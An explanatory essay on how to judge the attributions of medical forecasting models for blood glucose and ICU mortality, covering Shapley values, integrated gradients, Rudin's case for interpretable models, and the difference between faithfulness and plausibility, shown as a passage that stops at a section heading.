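# Judging the explanations of medical forecasting models when the true importance of inputs is unknown

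## Medical forecasts, their explanations and the missing answer key

A medical forecasting model is a computer program that uses a patient's past data to predict a number about their future, such as blood glucose in half an hour or the chance of death within two days. Many of these models now also give an explanation, usually a list of the inputs that raised or lowered the forecast. Researchers can check a forecast against what later happens, but they cannot check an explanation this way because no hospital record or sensor log contains the correct list of reasons. They therefore have to judge explanations by indirect signs, and it is not obvious how far any of those signs can be trusted.

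### What goes in and what comes out

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little leaves glucose high, which over the years damages nerves, kidneys and eyes. Too much can push glucose below 70 mg/dL, the threshold of hypoglycaemia, and a severe episode can cause seizures and occasionally death. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026) reviews models built to warn of these swings. Their inputs are usually past glucose readings from a sensor under the skin, the carbohydrate the patient has eaten, the insulin doses taken with meals and sometimes exercise. They predict the glucose value, most often 30 or 60 minutes ahead.

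These forecasts are decent but far from exact. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared eight forecasters on the same pool of public data. The best had a typical error of about 20 mg/dL when forecasting thirty minutes ahead, compared with about 26 mg/dL for repeating the last sensor reading.

Intensive care has used forecasts for longer. The Simplified Acute Physiology Score II (SAPS II) combines 12 physiological measurements, the patient's age, the type of admission and three chronic illnesses into a total, which a formula converts to a probability of death. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside SOFA, another common score, which grades how badly the organs are failing. SOFA's designers meant it to describe a patient's state and warned against using it to estimate an individual's risk of death,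 but it often serves as a benchmark for mortality models.

*An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* (Britsch, Britsch and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with both scores, using the records of 9,786 stays at a German university hospital, half for training and half for testing. On the first day the model uses 131 inputs, including blood pressure, lactate and drug doses; on later days it also uses the changes since the day before. Once a day it gives the probability that the patient will die in intensive care within 48 hours. The usual accuracy measure for such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen day followed by such a death gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen day that isn't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On the test patients the model reached 0.886, against 0.773 for SAPS II (combined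 with a workload score) and 0.719 for SOFA.

### Black boxes, interpretable models and attributions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Intensive care has both kinds. APACHE III, another mortality score, was published without its full equation and coefficients, which were withheld as company property. The Britsch model is too complicated. Its output comes from a large collection of decision trees, each correcting the ones before it, and nobody could follow the calculation by reading it through.

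An interpretable model is restricted in form so that a person can read how its inputs produce its output. SAPS II comes close, since a doctor can see how many points each measurement adds. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, typically because the model itself is unreadable. Researchers use these terms loosely. Britsch and colleagues call their model interpretable because it has post hoc explanations, but by Rudin's definitions it is a black box.

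Most of the explanations discussed here are attributions. An attribution is a number for how much one input raised or lowered one forecast. That change is relative to a reference value, which the method either compares with the input or substitutes for it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces the need for a reference value to the way people ordinarily assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Because a model can't simply leave out an input, someone has to choose a value to represent its absence.

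An all-black image is a reasonable reference input for a photograph, but the right reference for a patient is much less clear. Zero grams of carbohydrate is an ordinary value between meals, whereas nobody can survive a blood glucose of zero. Even a seemingly harmless choice about how to code an input can change its attribution. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simple model that uses height, weight and sex, with zero as the reference value for all three. If "male" is coded as 0, being male gets an attribution of 0. If "male" is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that every forecast stays the same, the attribution becomes −10.

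### Two formulas

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used explanation method, SHAP, on it. The inputs are the players and the forecast is the payoff. Write $D$ for the set of all inputs and $S$ for any group of them, and let $v(S)$ be the forecast when the inputs in $S$ have the patient's real values and all the others have their reference values. The attribution of input $i$ is

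$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Suppose every input starts at its reference value and the inputs switch to the patient's real values one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the forecast when input $i$ switches, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula supplies the weights for this average. Computing it exactly requires a forecast for every possible group of inputs. The Britsch model has 131 inputs, which form more than 10<sup>39</sup> groups, so in practice software uses sampling or shortcuts that exploit the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

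Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, works on models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, such as neural networks. Write $F$ for the model, $x$ for the patient's inputs and $x'$ for the reference values. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference values to the patient's values. At each point on the line, it measures how steeply the forecast changes with input $i$ alone. It then averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the total change in input $i$.

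The slope of a model's output at the patient's own values can miss an important input, because the output can level off as the input rises. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the slope alone would give no credit to the only input. A mortality model that has already reached its ceiling for a very sick patient would have the same problem.

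Both methods have a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the patient's forecast and the forecast at the reference values. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't determine how the total should be divided, and the two methods can divide it differently. For example, suppose a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, which have reference values of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point along the straight line from the reference values to the actual ones. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because whichever input is switched to its actual value last produces the whole rise. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, concede that it seems "somewhat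 subjective to prefer one result over the other".

### Why one can score accuracy but not attributions

Scoring a glucose forecaster is simple in principle. Half an hour after the forecast $\hat{y}$, the sensor records a value $y$. With $N$ such pairs, the standard error measure is the root mean square error:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(y_j-\hat{y}_j)^2}$$

The recorded values are imperfect because the sensor adds noise and measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. But they still serve as an answer key, and everyone who tests on the same data uses the same one.

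Risk forecasts are slightly harder to check, because nobody observes a patient's true risk, only whether the patient died. Grouping many forecasts solves most of that problem. Britsch and colleagues counted a day as high-risk when the model put the chance of death at 20% or more, and 45.2% of those days were followed by death within 48 hours. They could also compare forecast risks with death rates across the whole range of forecasts. Grouping can't be used to check attributions in the same way, because there is no recorded outcome to count.

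*SSMCGM-Stream*, which presented a glucose forecaster in October 2026, attributes the model's forecasts of low glucose to recent insulin and exercise. It also puts income at 10.3% of the influence that the patient's fixed characteristics have on the model's starting state. The first finding sounds right and the second is at least interesting, but no dataset records income's true share, so we can't check whether the 10.3% should be 4% or 25%.

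The gap has two parts that are easy to confuse, one about the body and the other about the model. To learn how much a particular dose lowered a particular patient's glucose after lunch, one would have to observe the same lunch on the same day without the dose, which is impossible. The model can be tested on any inputs, but the example of the smaller of two inputs shows that even full knowledge of a model does not settle how to divide credit between its inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. Researchers use "faithfulness" for the match between an explanation and what the model computes, and "plausibility" for the match between an explanation and medical expectations.

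Errors are hard to locate when the true importance of inputs is unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could separate faults in the model from faults in the attribution method or side effects of altering the data. For example, if an explanation of a glucose forecast credits insulin, which lowers glucose, with raising it, the attribution method may be wrong, or the explanation may correctly reflect a faulty model. Researchers know beforehand which inputs matter only in artificial data, where they plant the signal themselves.

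### Three models that past records cannot tell apart

A small invented case makes the problem concrete. Suppose a patient always takes 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate. Measure everything as a difference from this patient's average meal, so that zero carbohydrate and zero insulin stand for that meal, and use the average meal as the reference. Three models forecast the change in glucose, in mg/dL:

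| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 3 × carbs − 20 × insulin | 10 × insulin | 1 × carbs |
| Forecast for 60 g and 6 units above average | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| Attribution to carbs | +180 | 0 | +60 |
| Attribution to insulin | −120 | +60 | 0 |
| Forecast for 2 extra units without food | −40 | +20 | 0 |

In model A, switching carbohydrate from the average to 60 g above it raises the forecast by 180, and switching insulin lowers it by 120. The order of the switches doesn't change these effects, so the Shapley values are +180 and −120. Integrated gradients gives the same values because the slopes, 3 for carbohydrate and −20 for insulin, are constant.

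All three models forecast +60 for the large meal, and they agree on every other meal this patient has eaten. Because the patient's insulin has always been a tenth of carbohydrate, each formula reduces to 1 mg/dL per gram. The three models therefore have identical errors on every past record, under any error measure. Their forecasts differ only when the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate changes. For 2 extra units without food, model A forecasts a fall of 40, which is at least the right direction. Model B forecasts a rise of 20, and a patient who believed it might treat low glucose with more insulin.

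Knowing that insulin lowers glucose rules out models B and C but does not single out model A. Infinitely many other models fit the same records perfectly and also have insulin lowering glucose. One of them, 5 × carbs − 40 × insulin, gives attributions of +300 and −240 for the same meal.

Real patients are less regular, so their records carry some information about the separate effects of food and insulin, but a forecaster may make little use of it. When Jeffries and colleagues gave their best forecaster insulin and carbohydrate data as well as the glucose history, its 30-minute error fell only from 20.66 to 19.95 mg/dL, though the benefit was larger after meals. A model can evidently score well on average with little or no use of insulin data. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) argues for a similar reason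 that developers who choose a model by accuracy should also make sure it is physiologically sound. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) reports real counterparts to Model B, forecasters that reverse the effect of insulin in simulated patients.

The attributions in the table describe the three formulas correctly, and the +60 for insulin accurately reflects a flaw in model B. To calculate them, however, the method used each model's forecast for 60 g of extra carbohydrate with no extra insulin, a combination this patient has never had. This is harmless when the formula is linear, but with a complicated model the method can rely on forecasts in regions where the training data are sparse or absent, a problem that *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates with two correlated inputs.

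Another version of the Shapley value avoids such meals. Instead of resetting a missing input to a reference value, it fills the gap with values that occur in the data alongside the known inputs. In this patient's records, 60 g of extra carbohydrate always comes with 6 extra units of insulin, so knowing either input is enough to determine the forecast of +60. Whichever input comes first gets the full 60 and the other gets nothing, which averages out at +30 each. That holds for all three models, including model C, which ignores insulin. Chen and colleagues warn that credit can spread in this way to inputs a model does not use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the two versions depends on their purpose, since the version that resets inputs is true to the model and the other is true to the data. For a patient about to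 change a dose, the second version would hide the one difference between the models that matters. The same difficulty arises in intensive care, where doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is failing. The drug dose and the low pressure therefore tend to appear together, and a method has to divide the credit between them.

### What researchers use instead

Without an answer key, researchers judge explanations in several other ways. The most direct is to check agreement with known physiology using a direction test, in which they change one input, such as insulin, and see whether the forecast moves the way it should. To check ablation agreement, they remove or replace inputs and compare the resulting changes in the forecast with the attributions. They also test stability by retraining the model or slightly altering the input and measuring how much the explanation changes.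 In expert review, clinicians judge whether the explanations are correct, clear or useful. Some researchers instead measure how explanations affect decisions, by comparing the choices of clinicians who see them with the choices of those who do not.

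## Do models built to be interpretable need their explanations checked?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 journal article that medicine could avoid most of these problems by giving up black boxes. She claims that a post hoc explanation must differ from the black box somewhere, and that the person using it cannot tell where. An interpretable model doesn't have this problem, she argues, because it is its own exact explanation. She also claims that on structured data (tables of meaningful quantities such as age or lactate), an interpretable model is seldom less accurate than a black box.

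The argument works well for models short enough to print on a card. It works much less well for some glucose forecasters that researchers present as interpretable, because these are neural networks with a few readable parts. Even a model that fits on a card can be wrong about the body, so someone still has to check it against medical knowledge.

### Explanations that are separate from the model

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation, by which she means a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, must differ from the black box somewhere. If the two always matched, the explanation could replace the original. Her main example comes from criminal justice. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal record but not race. Both inputs correlate with race, so an imitation could use race instead and still reproduce most of the forecasts. It would then give a defendant a false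 account of what the original model computes.

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is weaker for attributions, because they don't imitate the model. A Shapley value is a precisely defined quantity that describes a model, and software can compute it exactly given enough time. It is an incomplete description, since the attributions for one meal don't show what the model would forecast for another. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which seems right. But clinicians usually see them presented as a list of reasons, with no mention of what they measure.

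Philosophers have objected on different grounds. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that the natural sciences are full of idealisations, deliberate distortions that help people understand something, such as the frictionless slope in physics. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that interpretable models are simplifications too. That is true, but an interpretable model such as a mortality score simplifies the patient, whereas a post hoc explanation simplifies the model that produced the forecast, so only the post hoc explanation can be wrong about how the forecast was produced.

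*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also makes a practical argument, that an approximate explanation can still help people use a black box. It cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when heat maps accompanied the model's output. In another, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. These results show that an explanation can be useful on average, but it could still mislead a doctor about a particular patient. A physicist who ignores friction knows when it matters, so the idealisation does little harm. The defence of post hoc explanations therefore depends heavily on whether their users know when to distrust them.

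Rudin thinks models built to be interpretable don't need their explanations checked. If an imitation agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell from the imitation alone whether a particular patient is among the other 10%. Anyone with access to both models can run them on that patient and compare the results, which is worth doing. But two models can give the same forecast for different reasons, as the re-arrest example shows. Attributions don't provide a second forecast, so this comparison isn't possible for them.

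*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. Many different explanations can fit the same decision, so the provider can choose a convenient one undetected. At best, an outsider can test whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. A hospital's software team is not normally an adversary, but it also has to choose a method and a reference value, and the resulting list doesn't show what another choice would have produced. Rudin's claim is a little too strong in principle, since a person with full access can catch some errors, but it is close to true for a clinician at the bedside.

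### Models a person can read from start to finish

Whether an interpretable model explains itself depends on what kind of model it is. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) lists the kinds usually used in medicine, including regressions with few inputs, shallow decision trees and additive models. Rudin also counts models as interpretable if they satisfy physical constraints or reflect other structural knowledge of their subject.

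Short scores are the clearest example of models built to be interpretable. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), from Rudin's group, presents an algorithm that uses hospital records to find accurate scores with whole-number points and a fixed limit on the number of inputs. One of these scores predicts death in hospital from 15 inputs. Being 78 years old adds 11 points, being on a ventilator adds 9, and having blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) above 64 adds 7. The other 12 inputs also add points, and a total of 67 corresponds to a 50% risk.

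Nobody needs to test whether these points match the model, because the model makes its forecast by adding them up. They still depend on a reference value, which the card shows openly. It gives 0 points to anyone aged 45 or under, so this patient's 11 points for age are relative to a much younger person. The card's designers could have given 0 points to people in their late seventies and negative points to younger people, then shifted the risk table to match. Every patient would keep the same forecast, but this patient's attribution for age would drop from 11 to 0.

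A point also doesn't add a fixed amount of risk. Going from 4 points to 8 raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, whereas going from 63 to 67 raises it from 39.4% to 50.0%. How many percentage points a ventilator adds to a patient's risk therefore depends on the rest of the patient's score.

An additive model replaces the steps on the card with a curve for each input:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

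Here $x_1$ might be age and $f_1$ the curve that turns age into a contribution. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a popular version from Microsoft Research, the explainable boosting machine, whose contributions explain single forecasts exactly. Such a model can still be large. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, explainable boosting machines used around a thousand parameters, while the scorecards used at most 82. A person can inspect any one curve but would struggle to keep dozens in mind.

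Physiological equations are readable in another way, because each fitted number has a medical meaning. A glucose model of this type might describe how fast the gut absorbs carbohydrate and how strongly insulin lowers glucose, with a few numbers fitted to each patient. But the data may not determine those numbers. For the invented patient whose insulin always matched the carbohydrate, two formulas fitted the records equally well, although insulin was twice as strong in one as in the other. A doctor therefore couldn't rely on either formula for the patient's insulin sensitivity.

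Model B in that example is also readable, even though it treats insulin as raising glucose. Rudin argues that people can find and repair such errors more easily in a model they can read, not that readability prevents them. She uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works, and says that the weight a predictive model gives an input need not reflect cause and effect.

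*Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi, 2020) recounts a well-known error in which a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, because hospitals tended to treat these patients first and fewer of them died. On a scorecard, asthma would subtract points and a doctor would probably notice. Zhu and colleagues let users correct such faults by requiring the risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. They applied this constraint to bilirubin, blood urea nitrogen, level of consciousness and blood pressure, and found that the corrected scores were more accurate on patients from other hospitals.

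If designers repair a model by forcing it to agree with medical knowledge, that agreement is no longer evidence that the model learned anything correct from the data. The same applies when an expert picks the most sensible-looking of several equally accurate models, which Rudin regards as an advantage of having many good models. This may well be the right way to build a score, but the explanation then reflects the expert's beliefs as well as the patients' records.

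### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin supports her claim about accuracy partly with her own experience. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. She also offers a theoretical argument based on the "Rashomon set", all the models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. Limited data often can't show which of these models is best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, but this isn't guaranteed, and finding one can take heavy computation.

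*Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's later statement for the US Senate, limits the claim to tables of data with uncertain outcomes. She accepts that very complex models are useful for images and speech. Her medical example is 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients from a few features of their brain recordings. She considers it as accurate as any black box that anyone could build from the same data.

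In three comparisons, however, the black box scored higher. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) forecast deaths among intensive care patients, *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) forecast returns to hospital, and *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) forecast falls. All three used XGBoost as the black box, which, like the Britsch model, is a collection of decision trees. The figures are AUROCs.

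| Forecast | Readable model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.823 (logistic regression) | 0.855 |
| Readmission | 0.675 (logistic regression) | 0.696 |
| Falls | 0.91 (transparent points score) | 0.94 |

The mortality result is weak evidence of a difference, because the whole dataset contained only 191 deaths and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Logistic regression also scored slightly higher, 0.345 to 0.332, on a second measure that focuses on identifying the rare patients who die. The readmission gap is small but harder to dismiss, because the test set had 62,285 cases and the uncertainty range for XGBoost was only 0.691 to 0.701. For falls, the gap was wider on the second measure, at 0.85 against 0.92. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) also found that simple linear models were generally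 less accurate than XGBoost.

Rudin would probably reply that logistic regression is an old method and that these studies could have tried better interpretable ones. She has complained that researchers tune their favoured algorithm carefully and the simpler alternatives poorly. The scores by Zhu and colleagues are a fairer test. On patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data, a score with 40 inputs reached 0.864, and one with only 15 reached 0.859. APACHE IV and IVa, which need 142 inputs, reached 0.871 and 0.873. But APACHE is an established clinical score, so this comparison doesn't show how the new scores would do against modern machine learning. When Zhu and colleagues made that comparison on their own training database, random forests, which average many decision trees, were still the most accurate, though they needed about a million parameters.

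On this evidence, a good interpretable model for hospital records is usually slightly less accurate than a black box, and sometimes perhaps just as accurate. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. Rudin wants regulators to forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions when someone can build an equally accurate interpretable model. Read literally, this rule might still allow the black box for falls, which scored 0.03 higher than the interpretable model. Her original article also proposes a weaker rule that would be much easier to enforce, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

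How much accuracy interpretable models lose in glucose forecasting is less clear, because a sensor trace is neither ordinary tabular data nor an image. De Bois and colleagues tested several models on six people with type 1 diabetes. Thirty minutes ahead, a single decision tree had a typical error of 23.87 mg/dL and the best neural network 19.27, but a single tree is a weak competitor. *SSMCGM-Stream* compares one-hour forecasts by mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of sign. A linear model's error was 23.13 mg/dL, against 14.42 for LightGBM, another collection of trees, and 18.23 for repeating the last sensor reading. A linear model can repeat the last reading by giving it a weight of one and every other input zero, so a well-fitted one should not do so much worse. The result probably reflects a poor fit and is little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using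 an interpretable model.

### Neural networks with readable parts

Some developers try to avoid the choice between accuracy and readability by building a neural network whose inner parts a person can inspect. De Bois and colleagues did this for glucose with RETAIN, a design that other researchers had introduced for detecting heart failure. It uses attention, a set of weights that the network calculates afresh for each forecast to emphasise some moments and inputs over others. Write $x_{i,j}$ for input $j$ at time $i$. The forecast is then

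$$\hat y=b+\sum_{i,j}c_{i,j}(x)\,x_{i,j}$$

Each term is one input's contribution at one moment, and the terms plus the constant $b$ add up exactly to the forecast. RETAIN's error on the same six people was 20.29 mg/dL, about 1 mg/dL higher than the best black-box model's.

The formula looks like a linear regression, but the coefficients $c_{i,j}(x)$ are not fixed. Two neural networks calculate them from the patient's history of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate. A dose of insulin can therefore change the forecast by changing the coefficient on glucose, and this effect is then counted as glucose's contribution. When coefficients can depend on the inputs, the same output can have more than one explanation. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs, 2 and 5, to give 10. One can treat the 5 as a coefficient and attribute the whole 10 to the first input, or treat the 2 as a coefficient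 and attribute it all to the second, and the contributions add up exactly to the output either way.

One of De Bois and colleagues' main conclusions is that RETAIN does not use readings more than an hour old, because the contributions of those readings are close to zero. But the readings also enter the networks that calculate the coefficients, so they could still influence the forecast. Removing them and running the model again would show whether they do. Attention weights can also change when researchers retrain the same network.

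*SSM-CGM* (Isaac, Collin and Patel, 2025) takes a related approach. Its forecaster is a state-space model, which keeps a running numerical summary of the past, called the hidden state, and updates it with each new reading. It uses much of the design of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a widely used neural forecaster, including its variable-selection weights. These positive weights add up to one and set how much of each input goes into a mixture for the rest of the network. A second set of weights shows how strongly each past moment enters the hidden state.

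A variable-selection weight is not an attribution, because it multiplies a transformed version of the input, and a large weight on a small quantity may have little effect. The weight is also always positive, so it can't show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast. Among the fixed characteristics, the participant's identity number received 47% of the weight, which suggests that people differ but doesn't show how. The weights on past moments leave out a direct path from the current input to the output, which would otherwise dominate them.

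Isaac and colleagues' data came from 741 people without type 1 diabetes and included no records of meals or insulin, so they trained a separate program on another 45 people to infer meals from the glucose trace. It found 80% of the meals, and 72% of the meals it flagged were real. The forecaster also received these flags for the hour it had to predict, as a stand-in for planned meals. Since the program infers a meal from six hours of glucose readings, a flag may contain information about the values the model is meant to forecast. Isaac and colleagues list meal flags among the model's most helpful inputs, but some of that importance could come from this leak.

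Isaac and colleagues describe their explanations as associations and call them "hypothesis-generating". They also ran simulations in which a large rise in heart rate lowered predicted glucose by up to 5 mg/dL on average, as one might expect from exercise.

### SSMCGM-Stream in detail

SSMCGM-Stream, the successor to that model, comes from two of the same researchers at Harvard Medical School. Its data are better suited to explaining glucose, since they cover 497 people with type 1 diabetes and include insulin, meals and exercise. Every five minutes the model updates a hidden state of 128 numbers. The paper splits this state, $h_t$, into a sum over inputs $k$ and time lags $\ell$:

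$$h_t=\sum_k \phi_k,\qquad \phi_k=C_t^{(k)\top}\sum_{\ell\ge 0}\bar A_t^{\,\ell}\,\bar B\,u^{(k)}_{t-\ell}$$

Here $u^{(k)}_{t-\ell}$ is the scaled value of input $k$ from $\ell$ steps ago. The matrix $\bar B$ adds it to the model's memory, $\bar A_t$ makes it fade a little at each step, and $C_t^{(k)}$ converts the memory into the hidden state. If the fading factor were a constant 0.9, an insulin dose would keep 28% of its initial weight after an hour, or twelve steps. The sum separates the parts of the hidden state that came from different inputs at different times, such as insulin 40 minutes ago and glucose 10 minutes ago. In the trained model, different parts of the memory had effective spans of roughly 10 to 95 minutes.

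This split is exact for the hidden state as the formula defines it, but the formula omits a term in the model's general update rule that adds the current input directly. As in RETAIN, the coefficients vary with the inputs.

The larger gap comes afterwards, when a second component, the decoder, turns the hidden state into a glucose forecast. The decoder runs forward over the next three hours in five-minute steps and includes a nonlinear neural network. It also receives the time of day and the patient's fixed characteristics directly, and the split of the hidden state does not show their influence by this route.

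An input can supply most of a model's hidden state but contribute little to its forecast. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, a 10 that comes entirely from past glucose and a 1 that comes entirely from insulin. The decoder multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by −20, so it forecasts a fall of 19 mg/dL. Glucose supplies 91% of the state, yet insulin causes the whole fall. This is easy to correct for when the multipliers are fixed, but in a nonlinear decoder the effective multiplier for insulin can depend on glucose, meals and every other input. Dividing the forecast among the inputs would then require a method such as integrated gradients and a choice of reference value, just as it would for a black box.

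The paper nonetheless uses shares of the hidden state to explain individual forecasts, attributing predicted low glucose to recent insulin and exercise. But a share has no sign and isn't measured in units of glucose, so it can't show whether insulin lowered the forecast or by how much.

The model has another readable part, a set of response curves for planned meals and insulin doses. Each curve has the form

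$$\kappa(t)=\frac{t}{\tau}\,e^{\,1-t/\tau}$$

where $t$ is the time since the action and $\tau$ is a number learned from the data. The curve starts at zero, rises to a peak of 1 at time $\tau$ and then declines. The learned peaks came at about 30 minutes for carbohydrate, 65 for insulin, 115 for fat and 145 for protein. That carbohydrate acts before insulin is a real finding from the data, and a plausible one. The single smooth hump is not, because the formula allows no other shape. The model also multiplies each curve by a learned strength that is always positive. The curves therefore describe when an action has its effect, and the decoder determines whether glucose goes up or down.

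This readability came with almost no loss of accuracy compared with black boxes. At three hours, SSMCGM-Stream had a mean absolute error of 27.05 mg/dL, against 26.90 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 27.22 for LightGBM. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.4 mg/dL in each figure. SSMCGM-Stream also trained about 95 times faster than the Transformer. But with 850,000 parameters and a nonlinear decoder, it is still a black box by Rudin's definition, so its accuracy doesn't show that a fully readable model could do as well.

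The paper's simulations of insulin show why the explanations need checking. Larger simulated meals raised predicted glucose more, and harder exercise lowered it more, as expected. But small simulated doses of insulin raised predicted glucose, and only higher doses lowered it substantially. The paper warns against reading this as cause and effect, for two reasons. Only about a third of cases involved a correction dose taken on its own, which makes insulin's separate effect hard to identify. People also choose their actions partly in response to their glucose, so a dose may often coincide with a rise that was already under way.

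This explanation is reasonable, and it matches the invented patient who always took insulin with food. The paper does not test it, for example by retraining the model on isolated doses. The model did better on timing. When a simulated patient ate 40 g of carbohydrate, taking 3 units of insulin beforehand produced a smaller rise in glucose than taking it with the meal or afterwards. The readable curves did not reveal the insulin problem, because a peak at 65 minutes looks plausible whether the effect is a rise or a fall. Even ARIMAX, a simple linear forecaster that is fully readable, can reverse an effect of insulin.

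The paper tests some of its explanations. To measure the importance of fixed characteristics such as income, it shuffles each one among participants and records how much the starting state and the one-hour forecast change. It also reveals planned actions to the decoder and measures the average shift in the forecast, which was largest for insulin and carbohydrate. This second test gives direct evidence about how future actions affect the forecast, but it doesn't test the hidden-state attributions, which describe past inputs.

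Another test covers a language model that explains the results to patients. The researchers changed the predicted minimum glucose and checked whether the text repeated the changed number. Language models with at least 1.5 billion parameters gave the specific value in 80% of cases, and the smallest model did so in 56%. A separate filter blocks any number the forecaster did not produce. The paper therefore calls the final text "faithful by construction", but it is faithful only to the forecaster's output. If the attribution wrongly identifies exercise as the cause of a predicted low, the language model can repeat the mistake and still pass.

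The paper reports none of the usual checks on the hidden-state attributions themselves. There is no test of whether removing past insulin or exercise records changes the forecast as the attributions imply, and no test on artificial data where the true importance of each input is known. The paper also doesn't report comparing attributions across retrained copies of the model or having clinicians review them. The code is public and researchers can request the data, so others could run most of these tests.

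## Faithfulness and plausibility

When SSMCGM-Stream attributes a forecast of low glucose to recent insulin, the explanation is plausible because insulin lowers glucose. It would be just as plausible if the model had actually based the forecast on the time of day, but it would not be faithful. Researchers often measure plausibility and then draw conclusions about faithfulness from it.

### What the two words mean

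In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Researchers in medical AI now use these definitions too. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains a separate program on explanations that people wrote and uses it to describe a model's decisions. The program's text will resemble human explanations, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a forecast of re-arrest, because the judge will take it as the model's actual reasoning.

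Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the odd highlights would lead them to doubt the wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

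The definition of faithfulness doesn't specify what a model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed answer, only assumptions that researchers make when they design tests. One is that two models reason in the same way if they make the same predictions. Models A, B and C from the invented patient's records make the same predictions for every meal the patient has eaten, so by this assumption a faithful method should explain them identically. But model A would forecast that glucose falls after extra insulin, while model B would forecast that it rises. The assumption is reasonable only if it requires the same predictions for every possible input, including meals the patient has never had.

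Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to be unfaithful somewhere, because it simplifies the model. They want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and ranges of input. Explanations of glucose forecasts, for example, might be reliable overnight but poor after meals.

### A flawed model, truly explained

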